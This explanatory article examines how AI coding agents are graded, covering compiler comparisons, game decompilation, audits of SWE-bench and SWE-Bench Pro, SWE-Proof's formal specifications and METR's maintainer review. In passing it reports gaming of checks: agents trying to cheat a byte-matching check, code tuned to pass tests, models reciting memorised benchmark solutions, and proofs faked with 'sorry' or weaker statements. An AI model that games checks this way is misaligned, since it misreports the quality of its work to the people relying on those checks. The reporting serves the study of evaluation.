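Two compilers can disagree even when the new one is correct. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can disagree about a program that contains one. Regehr once gave Codex such a program by mistake, and the agent went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that might not have existed. He noticed and discarded its work. The trusted compiler can also be wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 bugs that they found with Csmith. Every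 compiler they tested sometimes generated wrong code without warning. If two compilers make the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

Comparison also requires inputs that reach every part of the program. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, checked Java translations of old programs against the originals, which were written in the business language COBOL. An agent searched for inputs that would reach branches earlier inputs had missed. The two versions agreed on every accepted test, but in the one program that was not open source, the tests reached only 91.9% of the branches, so an error in the other 8.1% would have gone unnoticed.

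### What the tests did not reward

The new compiler produces slower programs with all its optimisations turned on than GCC does with optimisation turned off. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found code in the compiler for one standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same value twice, but saw no sign of the optimisation in the machine code from a few tests. A test of correctness would not detect this, because a program that repeats a calculation still gives the right answer. Regehr suggests counting the instructions that compiled programs execute and giving the agents GCC's unoptimised output as a baseline. He guesses that the agents would then have done much better, but nobody tested this on the project.

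The compiler also accepts many programs that it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data record. Building Linux or PostgreSQL cannot expose this fault because their code is valid. To catch it, the tests would need to include invalid programs and require an error message for each. Shape of Code points to a free collection of such tests that someone could have added.

Other parts were missing or unfinished. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler produced code that took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage instead. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but both still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions in his demonstration. He called the quality of the Rust code reasonable but far below an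 expert's.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. But he thought several design choices showed "optimization toward passing tests" rather than toward general solutions, and he expected the compiler to work poorly on programs unlike its tests.

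Regehr's experiment, published two weeks later, suggests that the problem was less severe for ordinary valid programs. He had thought the compiler might be so specialised for its tests that no reasonable number of repairs would make it work on other programs. Eleven repairs were enough for the programs that his tools generate. Lattner's criticism is better supported for speed and for invalid programs, where the agents had little reason to improve the compiler.

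### Rebuilding video games from the finished program

Some programmers reconstruct the source code of finished video games so that they can modify the games or run them on new machines. This is called decompilation, because it reverses a compiler's work. In "matching" decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game, using the original compiler and settings. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this gives agents a clear pass-or-fail test that they can keep running for hours without a person.

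The check has almost no false acceptances where a game's behaviour is concerned, because identical machine code does the same thing, so agents can retry safely. False rejections are common, since a function that behaves correctly can fail for storing a number in a different place. The check also does not measure whether people can read the code. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, says a good match should also look like something a developer of the time might have written.

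Matching a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator, who complained that people were using AI to finish volunteers' projects without contributing to them, and were rushing out versions of games that barely worked. The automatic check explains only part of the speed. According to TechSpot, many of the recent successes built on five or six years of volunteer work, and the tools had also improved.

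The developer Maurice Heumann tried decompilation first without an automatic comparison and then with one. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how three agents rebuilt a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But much of the code was wrong, because the agents had misidentified data types, invented some logic and left out other parts. The reviewer had access to the original game, but it often accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments instead of checking the code against the game. Bun's reviewers, by contrast, did not see the author's reasoning.

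Heumann then added a byte-for-byte check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October, the rebuilt game was fully playable and contained 99% of the original's functions, with 83% matching exactly. Functions that don't match may behave correctly, but the byte comparison cannot confirm it.

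## Tests borrowed from past code changes: the audits of SWE-bench

Like the byte-for-byte check in game decompilation, ordinary tests can reject working code if a programmer wrote them for one particular change. This has become a serious problem for SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks whose scores AI companies use to promote new models.

### How an old bug fix becomes a task

When someone finds a bug in an open-source project, they usually describe it in a report called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. The pull request often includes new tests to catch the bug if it returns.

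The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turned past code changes from 12 Python projects into tasks. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The agent does not see the human-written fix, called the reference solution or "gold patch", or the tests that came with it.

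The grade depends on two groups of these hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they should show whether the agent fixed the bug. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so a failure means the agent broke something else. An agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

This method gives a benchmark hundreds of realistic tasks with checks that take almost no effort to run. But the developers wrote those tests for another purpose. Suppose a developer fixes a bug by adding a function and writes a test that calls the function by name. This is sensible when the function and the test arrive in the same pull request, but unfair to someone else who has to fix the bug without knowing the name. The issue may also leave out decisions that the developers reached in a long discussion elsewhere.

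OpenAI knew about some of these problems when it released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Scale AI later released SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to be harder. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI also added lists of requirements to the task descriptions so that agents would have less to guess.

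### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. It ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

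The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rate for all 500 problems would need a representative sample. If the engineers were right, at least 82 problems are flawed, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This minimum assumes that the other 362 problems are all sound. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the share at 5% to 10%. They had inspected 40 problems that five leading systems all failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and applied that rate only to problems that few or none of the systems had solved.

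A sample chosen from problems that a model failed is also likely to miss problems whose tests are too weak, because a model tends to pass those.

OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

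To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could change its approach as it went. Another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of the fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a task's description and gold patch, including the line numbers, from its ID number alone.

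Memorization is especially useful when the tests are too strict, because a model that has memorized the developer's choice of name can pass a test that rejects correct fixes using other names. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model that had not been trained on the solutions could score at most 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

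### Four flaws in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's recommendation to switch to SWE-Bench Pro lasted five months. The day after the announcement, a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, carried out with Claude's help, and urged people not to switch. OpenAI began its own audit after the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

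In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and records of models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, several times per task, before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real number could be higher.

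The audit sorted the flaws into four types. These examples come from both benchmarks:

- Overly strict tests require one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix without a function of that name fails, which is a false rejection.
- Underspecified prompts omit behaviour that the tests require. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues at once, but the task describes only one. Agents that fix the described issue often fail the tests for the other two, which is again a false rejection.
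- Low-coverage tests leave out part of the task. In NodeBB, a program for running online forums, people with an invitation were supposed to be able to register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address anyway, so a solution that still demands one can pass. This is a false acceptance.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* places OpenAI's example in the OpenLibrary project, where the prompt shows one space at the start of some text and the hidden tests expect two. An agent that follows the prompt fails, which is a false rejection.

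A test can also cause both errors at once. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". Its developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and requires the answer "false", so correct code fails and code with the bug passes.

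The best model's score of 80.3% suggests that not every broken task rejected correct work. The model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents considered broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or already known the answer. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

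In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured the effect of strict tests by listing the names they depend on in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. Of its 98 graded tasks, 25 had a test that relied on a name or file path the agent could not have inferred. The parts of a program with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. Across four other benchmarks, Ding found the same problem in at least a third of tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

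### Agents and engineers as auditors

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the types of flaw that the agents reported in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers called more tasks broken and more often gave a task several labels. The two groups disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30).

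One possible reason is that an overly strict test leaves evidence. When a test cannot find `get_annotation`, the record of the failed run includes an error with that name. A missing test produces no error, so an auditor has to read the description and notice that part of it is untested. The independent audit, which used a random sample, reported that lenient tests were a very common problem and that many barely checked the required behaviour.

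OpenAI concluded that the agents were conservative, since they found the same broad problems as the engineers but undercounted them. That conclusion assumes the engineers were right when the two disagreed. The agents still seem useful for a first pass, because having five engineers review each of 286 tasks requires 1,430 reviews.

OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so others cannot recalculate a model's score on the tasks that passed the audit. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail listing what the reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume and any steps taken to prevent leaks. The trail would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

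### Errors that push a score in opposite directions

False rejections lower a benchmark score and false acceptances raise it. With p again as the share of attempts that are correct, and a and r as the false acceptance and false rejection rates, the reported score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a benchmark's tests accept 30% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones. Three agents of different ability would receive these scores:

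| Patches that are really correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 3% | 75% |

The weakest agent's score is twice what it should be, and the strongest agent's is 15 points too low. The middle agent gets the right score only because the errors cancel out, and a fifth of its accepted patches are wrong. The real gap between the weakest and strongest agents is 70 points, but the measured gap is 35. The gap is multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is also the strength of the learning signal when such tests serve as a reward in training.

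On real benchmarks, a and r differ between models. For example, a model that has memorized the gold patches has a lower r, and so a higher score, than an equally skilled model that has not.

Correcting only one type of error can make a score less accurate. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for false acceptances by having an agent write new tests for requirements in the prompt that a patch might violate. It kept a test only if the gold patch passed it, and a second agent removed tests that required more than the prompt did. The new tests rejected 61 of the 805 runs that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro they rejected 219 of 751, which lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. But the study did not check how many of the 711 runs that had failed Pro's original tests were correct, so 36.4% may be too low.

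Adding tests can also create new false rejections. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 Verified tasks. When its creators inspected the results, they found that the new tests for 53 tasks depended on peculiarities of the gold patch, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

### Scores with a range

Most benchmarks count every patch that passes the tests as right, even if nobody has confirmed it. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, proposes calculating how much a result could change depending on whether the patches that have been neither confirmed nor refuted are right. For a single score, the upper bound counts every patch that no test has refuted as right, while the lower bound counts only confirmed patches. A SWE-bench score is the upper bound. More tests can only lower it, since they never confirm a patch. Raising the lower bound takes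 other evidence, such as a match with the developer's fix or a maintainer's review.

Comparing two agents takes more care, because one agent's undecided patches may be right while the other's are wrong. Suppose agent A passes 50 of 100 tasks and reviewers have confirmed 30 of those patches, while agent B passes 45 with 28 confirmed. If A's undecided patches are all wrong and B's are all right, B leads by 15 tasks. In the reverse case, A leads by 22. Treating all the undecided patches alike gives too narrow a range, with A ahead by 5 if they are all right and by 2 if they are all wrong. The full range assumes that the two agents never submitted the same undecided patch, since identical patches must share a verdict. Nafis calls a comparison "decided" if one side wins across the whole range and "open" otherwise, so this one is open.

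Some comparisons stay open no matter how many tests are run. If A and B had the same number of confirmed patches, they would stay tied even if tests refuted every other patch. Nafis ran into such a case while comparing methods for choosing among AI-written fixes to Java bugs. After 34.7 hours of computing time on extra tests, the comparison was still open. Nafis settled it in 0.8 hours by rerunning copies of the developers' own fixes that the stored results had wrongly recorded as failures.

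Those copies show that some recorded failures are wrong, although the range treats them all as correct. A language model sometimes reproduces the developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the stored results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. When Nafis reran 80 failed copies from the collection, 71 gave a clear result and 68 of those passed. A true score can therefore lie above the upper end of its range, and by different amounts for different models. Counting failed copies of the developer's fix is a way to look for this problem without new test runs.

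Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to report four quantities: how many incorrect patches the checks detect, how many correct patches they retain, how many cases remain unresolved, and what the checking costs. Expressed as shares, the first two are 1 − a and 1 − r. The unresolved cases need their own count because they can outnumber the rest. The PatchDiff study examined by hand 77 of the accepted patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. The researchers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting every difference as an error would have overstated what they knew.

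Under the framework, evaluators should also record which tests an agent could use while it worked. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents revised their patches against AI-written tests they could see, and the patches were then graded on the benchmark's hidden tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible tests before revision, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. Revision raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests by 8 and the number that passed only the visible tests by 14.

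## Machine-checked proofs of code: the SWE-Proof experiment

Extra tests can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is correct, whereas a proof can cover every input. A proof checker is a program that takes a precise statement, such as "this function returns a sorted list for every input", and checks whether each step of a proposed proof follows from the rules of logic. SWE-Proof, released in September 2026, adds formal specifications and proofs to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

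### A sorting function with a faulty specification

The following code uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It defines a function that should sort a list of whole numbers, and proves that the output is always in ascending order:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ascending (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
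```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. A single test that sorts 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3 would expose the function. The specification is at fault because it does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Adding requirements one at a time rules out some wrong functions but lets others through:

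| The output must also... | A wrong function that still qualifies | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| be in ascending order | Return an empty list | Empty |
| have the same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| contain only numbers from the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain each number as often as the input does | None | – |

The last requirement makes the two before it unnecessary. Any function that meets it and returns its output in ascending order sorts every list correctly.

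A programmer can use induction to prove that a real sorting function works for every list. Suppose the function sets the first number aside, sorts the rest and then inserts the first number in the right place. The proof shows that the function works for an empty list, and that if it works for every list of n numbers, it also works for every list of n + 1. Together, these steps cover lists of every length.

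The proof still covers only what the specification covers. Many specifications include a precondition, which limits the inputs they cover. If the precondition is that no number appears twice, the function can do anything with the list 2, 2 and still meet the specification. The requirements in the table also concern only the output, so a sorting function could meet them however slowly it runs.

### Errors in the checker and in the statement

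A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a small component called the kernel checks every finished proof, so mistakes in the tools that found the proof do not matter. An agent can therefore try any number of proofs without increasing the chance that an invalid one is accepted, as long as the kernel is sound and the statement stays fixed.

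The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, the release notes for Lean (2026) described one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, true or false. A second, independently written checker had a different bug instead. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

An agent can also cheat without such a bug by proving an easier statement, or by using the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof as the stubs in the Bun port did for missing code. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index, guards against both. Someone supplies the intended theorem and a list of permitted assumptions, and the tool checks the agent's proof against them.

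Mathematicians also have to check that a proof matches its intended statement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a paper can have Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One of those papers is about a 1960 conjecture in algebra. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the argument for the conjecture itself.

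### From a bug report to a formal specification

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) built its benchmark by having AI agents write specifications for all 500 tasks. One task comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The library sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the chart's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the limits to form a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. Without the second condition, an enormous box would qualify, just as an empty list qualified as sorted.

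Proving an entire project correct would be impractical, so the agents covered only the functions that the fix changes or calls. They modelled the functions it changes. For each other function it calls, they either wrote a model or stated an axiom, an assumption about what the function does. They tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

Each task has specifications in three formal languages: Nagini, Velvet and Lean. Nagini checks Python code with added conditions, and Velvet is a small programming language inside Lean. Both rely on an automatic solver to find the proofs. In Lean itself, an agent writes the proof and Lean's kernel checks it. For comparison, each task also has a specification in structured English, which uses fixed sentence patterns such as "when this happens, the system shall do that".

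Before accepting a formal specification, the researchers' software confirmed that a model of the reference patch satisfied it and that a model of the buggy code did not. The software also made small changes to the correct models, such as replacing one operator with another. Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the specifications rejected 99.2% of the 25,457 altered versions. Some of the rest may have been harmless, because a change can affect something the specification is meant to leave open. AI auditors then tried to write incorrect programs that satisfied the specification, which went back for revision if they succeeded.

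The verifier checks a model of the fix rather than the Python patch that users run, and there is no proof that the two match. The researchers instead tested their models against the patched Python functions on 129.8 million inputs for SWE-bench Verified and found no disagreements, which is strong evidence that they match.

### The conditions and results

Ma and colleagues gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had up to 250 steps per task and could run commands and the project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests. The researchers varied what else it received and how they graded the result.

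In the formal runs with stricter grading, the agent submitted a patch and a model of the fix. The patch had to pass the hidden tests, the model had to satisfy the specification, and at least two of three AI judges had to agree that the patch and the model did the same thing. For the stricter grading of the baseline and plain-English runs, an AI auditor looked for errors in patches that had passed the tests. The ranges in the table cover the three formal languages.

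| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the stricter grading |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| Instructions to write its own plain-English specification | 84.2% | 57.2% (audit) |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% | – |
| The location and a verifier, and instructions to write its own formal specification | – | 89.6–92.0% |
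| A supplied formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
| A supplied plain-English specification | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

Supplying a formal specification raised the average pass rate on the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%. A specification also shows which functions need to change, but this explains only part of the gain, because supplying that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

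### Nearly a third of passing patches overturned

The auditor received the issue, the hidden tests, the formal specification and the project with the agent's patch applied. It wrote new tests to try to show that the patch was wrong. A test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference patch passed it. The researchers used software to rerun each test and confirm this, and they discarded tests of behaviour that the task did not require. If the auditor reached no clear result, the patch still counted as passing.

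The audit overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed the tests, or 31.5%. The paper reports this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks, in percentage points.

The appendix gives some reason to doubt this result. One passage states that nobody had yet run the audit on the baseline patches, although the main results and another part of the appendix include that audit. For agents that wrote their own plain-English specifications, the appendix also gives an audited pass rate of 59.8%, while the main results give 57.2%.

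Even if 134 is the right count, some of those patches may be acceptable. A patch can differ from the reference on an unusual input without being wrong, and in the PatchDiff study, researchers could not decide whether most of the differing patches they inspected were correct. Yao and colleagues required their new tests to follow from the task description, and they rejected only 7.6% of passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. The two rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different runs and methods, but a difference this large suggests that the choice of standard matters.

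### Does the specification have to be formal?

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. With a supplied formal specification, the average pass rate fell 0.9 points under the stricter grading, from 95.1% to 94.2%. With a supplied plain-English specification, it fell 17.8 points, because the auditor could still distinguish many passing patches from the reference.

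But the two losses come from different checks. For the plain-English runs, the auditor searched for an input on which the Python patch failed. Nobody made that search for the formal runs, where a verifier checked the model and AI judges compared the model with the patch. A proof is stronger evidence than a search, but only about the model, so the patch can still be wrong in a way that the model leaves out and the judges overlook.

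The results for agents that wrote their own formal specifications suggest that this happens. The stricter grading lowered their average pass rate by only 0.1 points. But AI auditors rejected about half of the specifications that accompanied successful patches. These agents also had no more information about the bug than the baseline agent, which lost 26.8 points in the counterexample audit. Their patches most likely had similar errors that the formal grading did not detect.

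Under the same audit, supplying a plain-English specification raised the audited pass rate from 58.2% to 80.0%. The share of passing patches that the audit overturned fell from 31.5% to about 18%, even though the auditor judged the patches against the Lean specification, which those agents had never seen. The specifications for a task can differ in substance. For one Django bug, the plain-English version has two requirements that none of the formal versions include.

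Formal specifications did not help on SWE-Bench Pro, where the fixes are about ten times as large. The researchers could build specifications in all four languages for 242 of its 266 Python tasks. The baseline agent passed the hidden tests for those tasks 61.2% of the time. The rate was between 55.8% and 59.9% with a supplied formal specification, and 73.1% with a plain-English one. Ma and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the core behaviour draws the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change. In the audit, the baseline rate fell to 17.4% and the plain-English rate to 31.4%.

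The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a good specification helps on small fixes, whether or not it is formal. Running the same counterexample audit on the patches from the formal runs could show whether proofs add any further benefit.

### The reference patch as the standard

The agents that wrote the benchmark's specifications could see the reference patch and the hidden tests. A model of the reference patch also had to satisfy each formal specification. The specifications therefore describe what the project's developers did, which can differ from what the person reporting the bug wanted.

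In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue proposes limiting certain threshold values to at most 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity. The hidden test requires infinity, so the formal specification does too. An agent that follows the issue fails the test, but the specification reveals the required value, which the issue does not contain. Ma and colleagues marked between 11 and 37 of the 500 specifications in each formal language as revealing such details, so some of the benefit of a supplied specification comes from repairing unfair tasks.

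More of the tasks may have this problem, because OpenAI's engineers had found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 82 of the same 500 tasks. Yet AI auditors checking for disagreements between issues and specifications across both benchmarks reported none in 3,002 cases. Earlier revisions had already removed many errors, but when an issue conflicts with the hidden tests, no revision can make the specification agree with both.

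Some changes also have no effect that these specifications can describe. The researchers could not build a formal specification for 22 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 16 of which only move or rename code. Such changes don't alter the values that a function returns, so a specification of those values can't distinguish the fix from the original.

### When the agent writes its own specification

A developer with a new bug report has no reference patch to derive a specification from. In a separate part of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a formal specification from only the issue and the project's code. Three AI auditors judged each specification, and 46.0% passed in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean.

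On average, 42.5% of specifications covered only part of what the issue required, which was the most common fault. For example, a bug may need changes to three functions, but the specification describes only one. An agent can then prove its version of that function correct and still leave the bug in place. About 13% of specifications would have rejected a correct fix.

This helps explain why agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications when they had only the issue. When they also knew which functions to change, they passed the stricter grading 91.1% of the time on average. Agents that knew those functions but wrote no specification passed 88.2% of the time, and they were graded on the tests alone. The difference is small and most of these conditions were run only once, but it fits the idea that the main difficulty is deciding what the specification must cover.

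Training may help as well. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a follow-up to *SWE-Proof*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to submit both a proved Nagini program and a patch for each task. The model's performance on both improved together. The reward for the patch came from the benchmark's hidden tests, so the result does not show how much the proofs contributed.

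### What the proofs cost

A successful check by the verifier took an average of only 25.8 seconds in Nagini, 10.5 in Lean and 6.0 in Velvet, but finding a proof that passes takes more work. When agents knew the location of the fix and wrote their own specifications, the verifier accepted 60% of their attempts in Lean but only 17% in Velvet. Lean lists the parts of the proof that are still missing, while a failed Velvet attempt often shows only that the solver found no proof. Agents called the Velvet verifier about nine times per task and the Lean verifier about twice.

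The baseline agent averaged about 12 turns per task. With Nagini, the agent averaged about 19 turns when it was given a specification and about 23 when it wrote its own.

Building the specifications took far more effort. The median reference patch in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, while the median specification file, which includes a model of the fix, has between 100 and 151 lines, depending on the formal language. Checking all the finished formal specifications for both benchmarks took 8.4 hours of computing time, and testing them against 23,482 correct and incorrect programs took another 87 hours. AI auditors produced 12,000 reports for the final checks alone.

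Ma and colleagues inspected some of the results by hand but considered it impractical to rederive them all, so most of the specifications depend on AI auditors' judgement of what each issue means. The construction process also needs a correct patch to start from, so although it can produce a benchmark from old bugs, it cannot supply the specification for a new bug.

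## Human review: maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

Tests and proofs check what a patch does, but maintainers also care whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project, because they have to read and change it for years afterwards. In practice, they make the final decision to merge a patch or send it back.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of maintainer review with the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. It asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and they rejected more than half.

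### A blind review of 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had produced the patches by running five models on the tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, including 265 that had passed the tests.

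METR mixed in 47 human-written patches, the reference solutions for a random half of the tasks. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch the project had merged.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

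METR asked the maintainers to apply their usual standards, with two exceptions. The automatic checks that a project normally runs on every change did not work on the old code, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's word that a patch had passed its tests. Nobody had told the agents to include tests, so the maintainers also had to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than usual.

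For the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had them review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found acceptable work for only one task, and correcting for this rate barely changed the results. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's engineers had found many tests in this benchmark that reject correct patches. If the tests wrongly failed more patches than METR's sample suggests, the real gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than reported.

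### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. A low acceptance rate for AI patches could therefore partly reflect strict reviewers. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its corrected rate is 50%.

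Before the correction, the acceptance rate averaged over the five models was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. After the correction, it was 24.2 points below. The correction divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Since this added 10.7 points, the average acceptance rate before the correction must have been about 23%.

| Average for the five models | Share of all attempts |
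|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Passed the tests, and a maintainer accepted the patch | 23% |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | 33% |

Of every 100 attempts, 58 passed the tests but only about 33 were good enough to merge, even after correcting for strict reviewers. About 42% of the patches that passed would not be merged, which METR describes as "roughly half". If the corrected figure is right, the tests accepted about 25 of the 67 patches that were not good enough, a false acceptance rate of more than a third.

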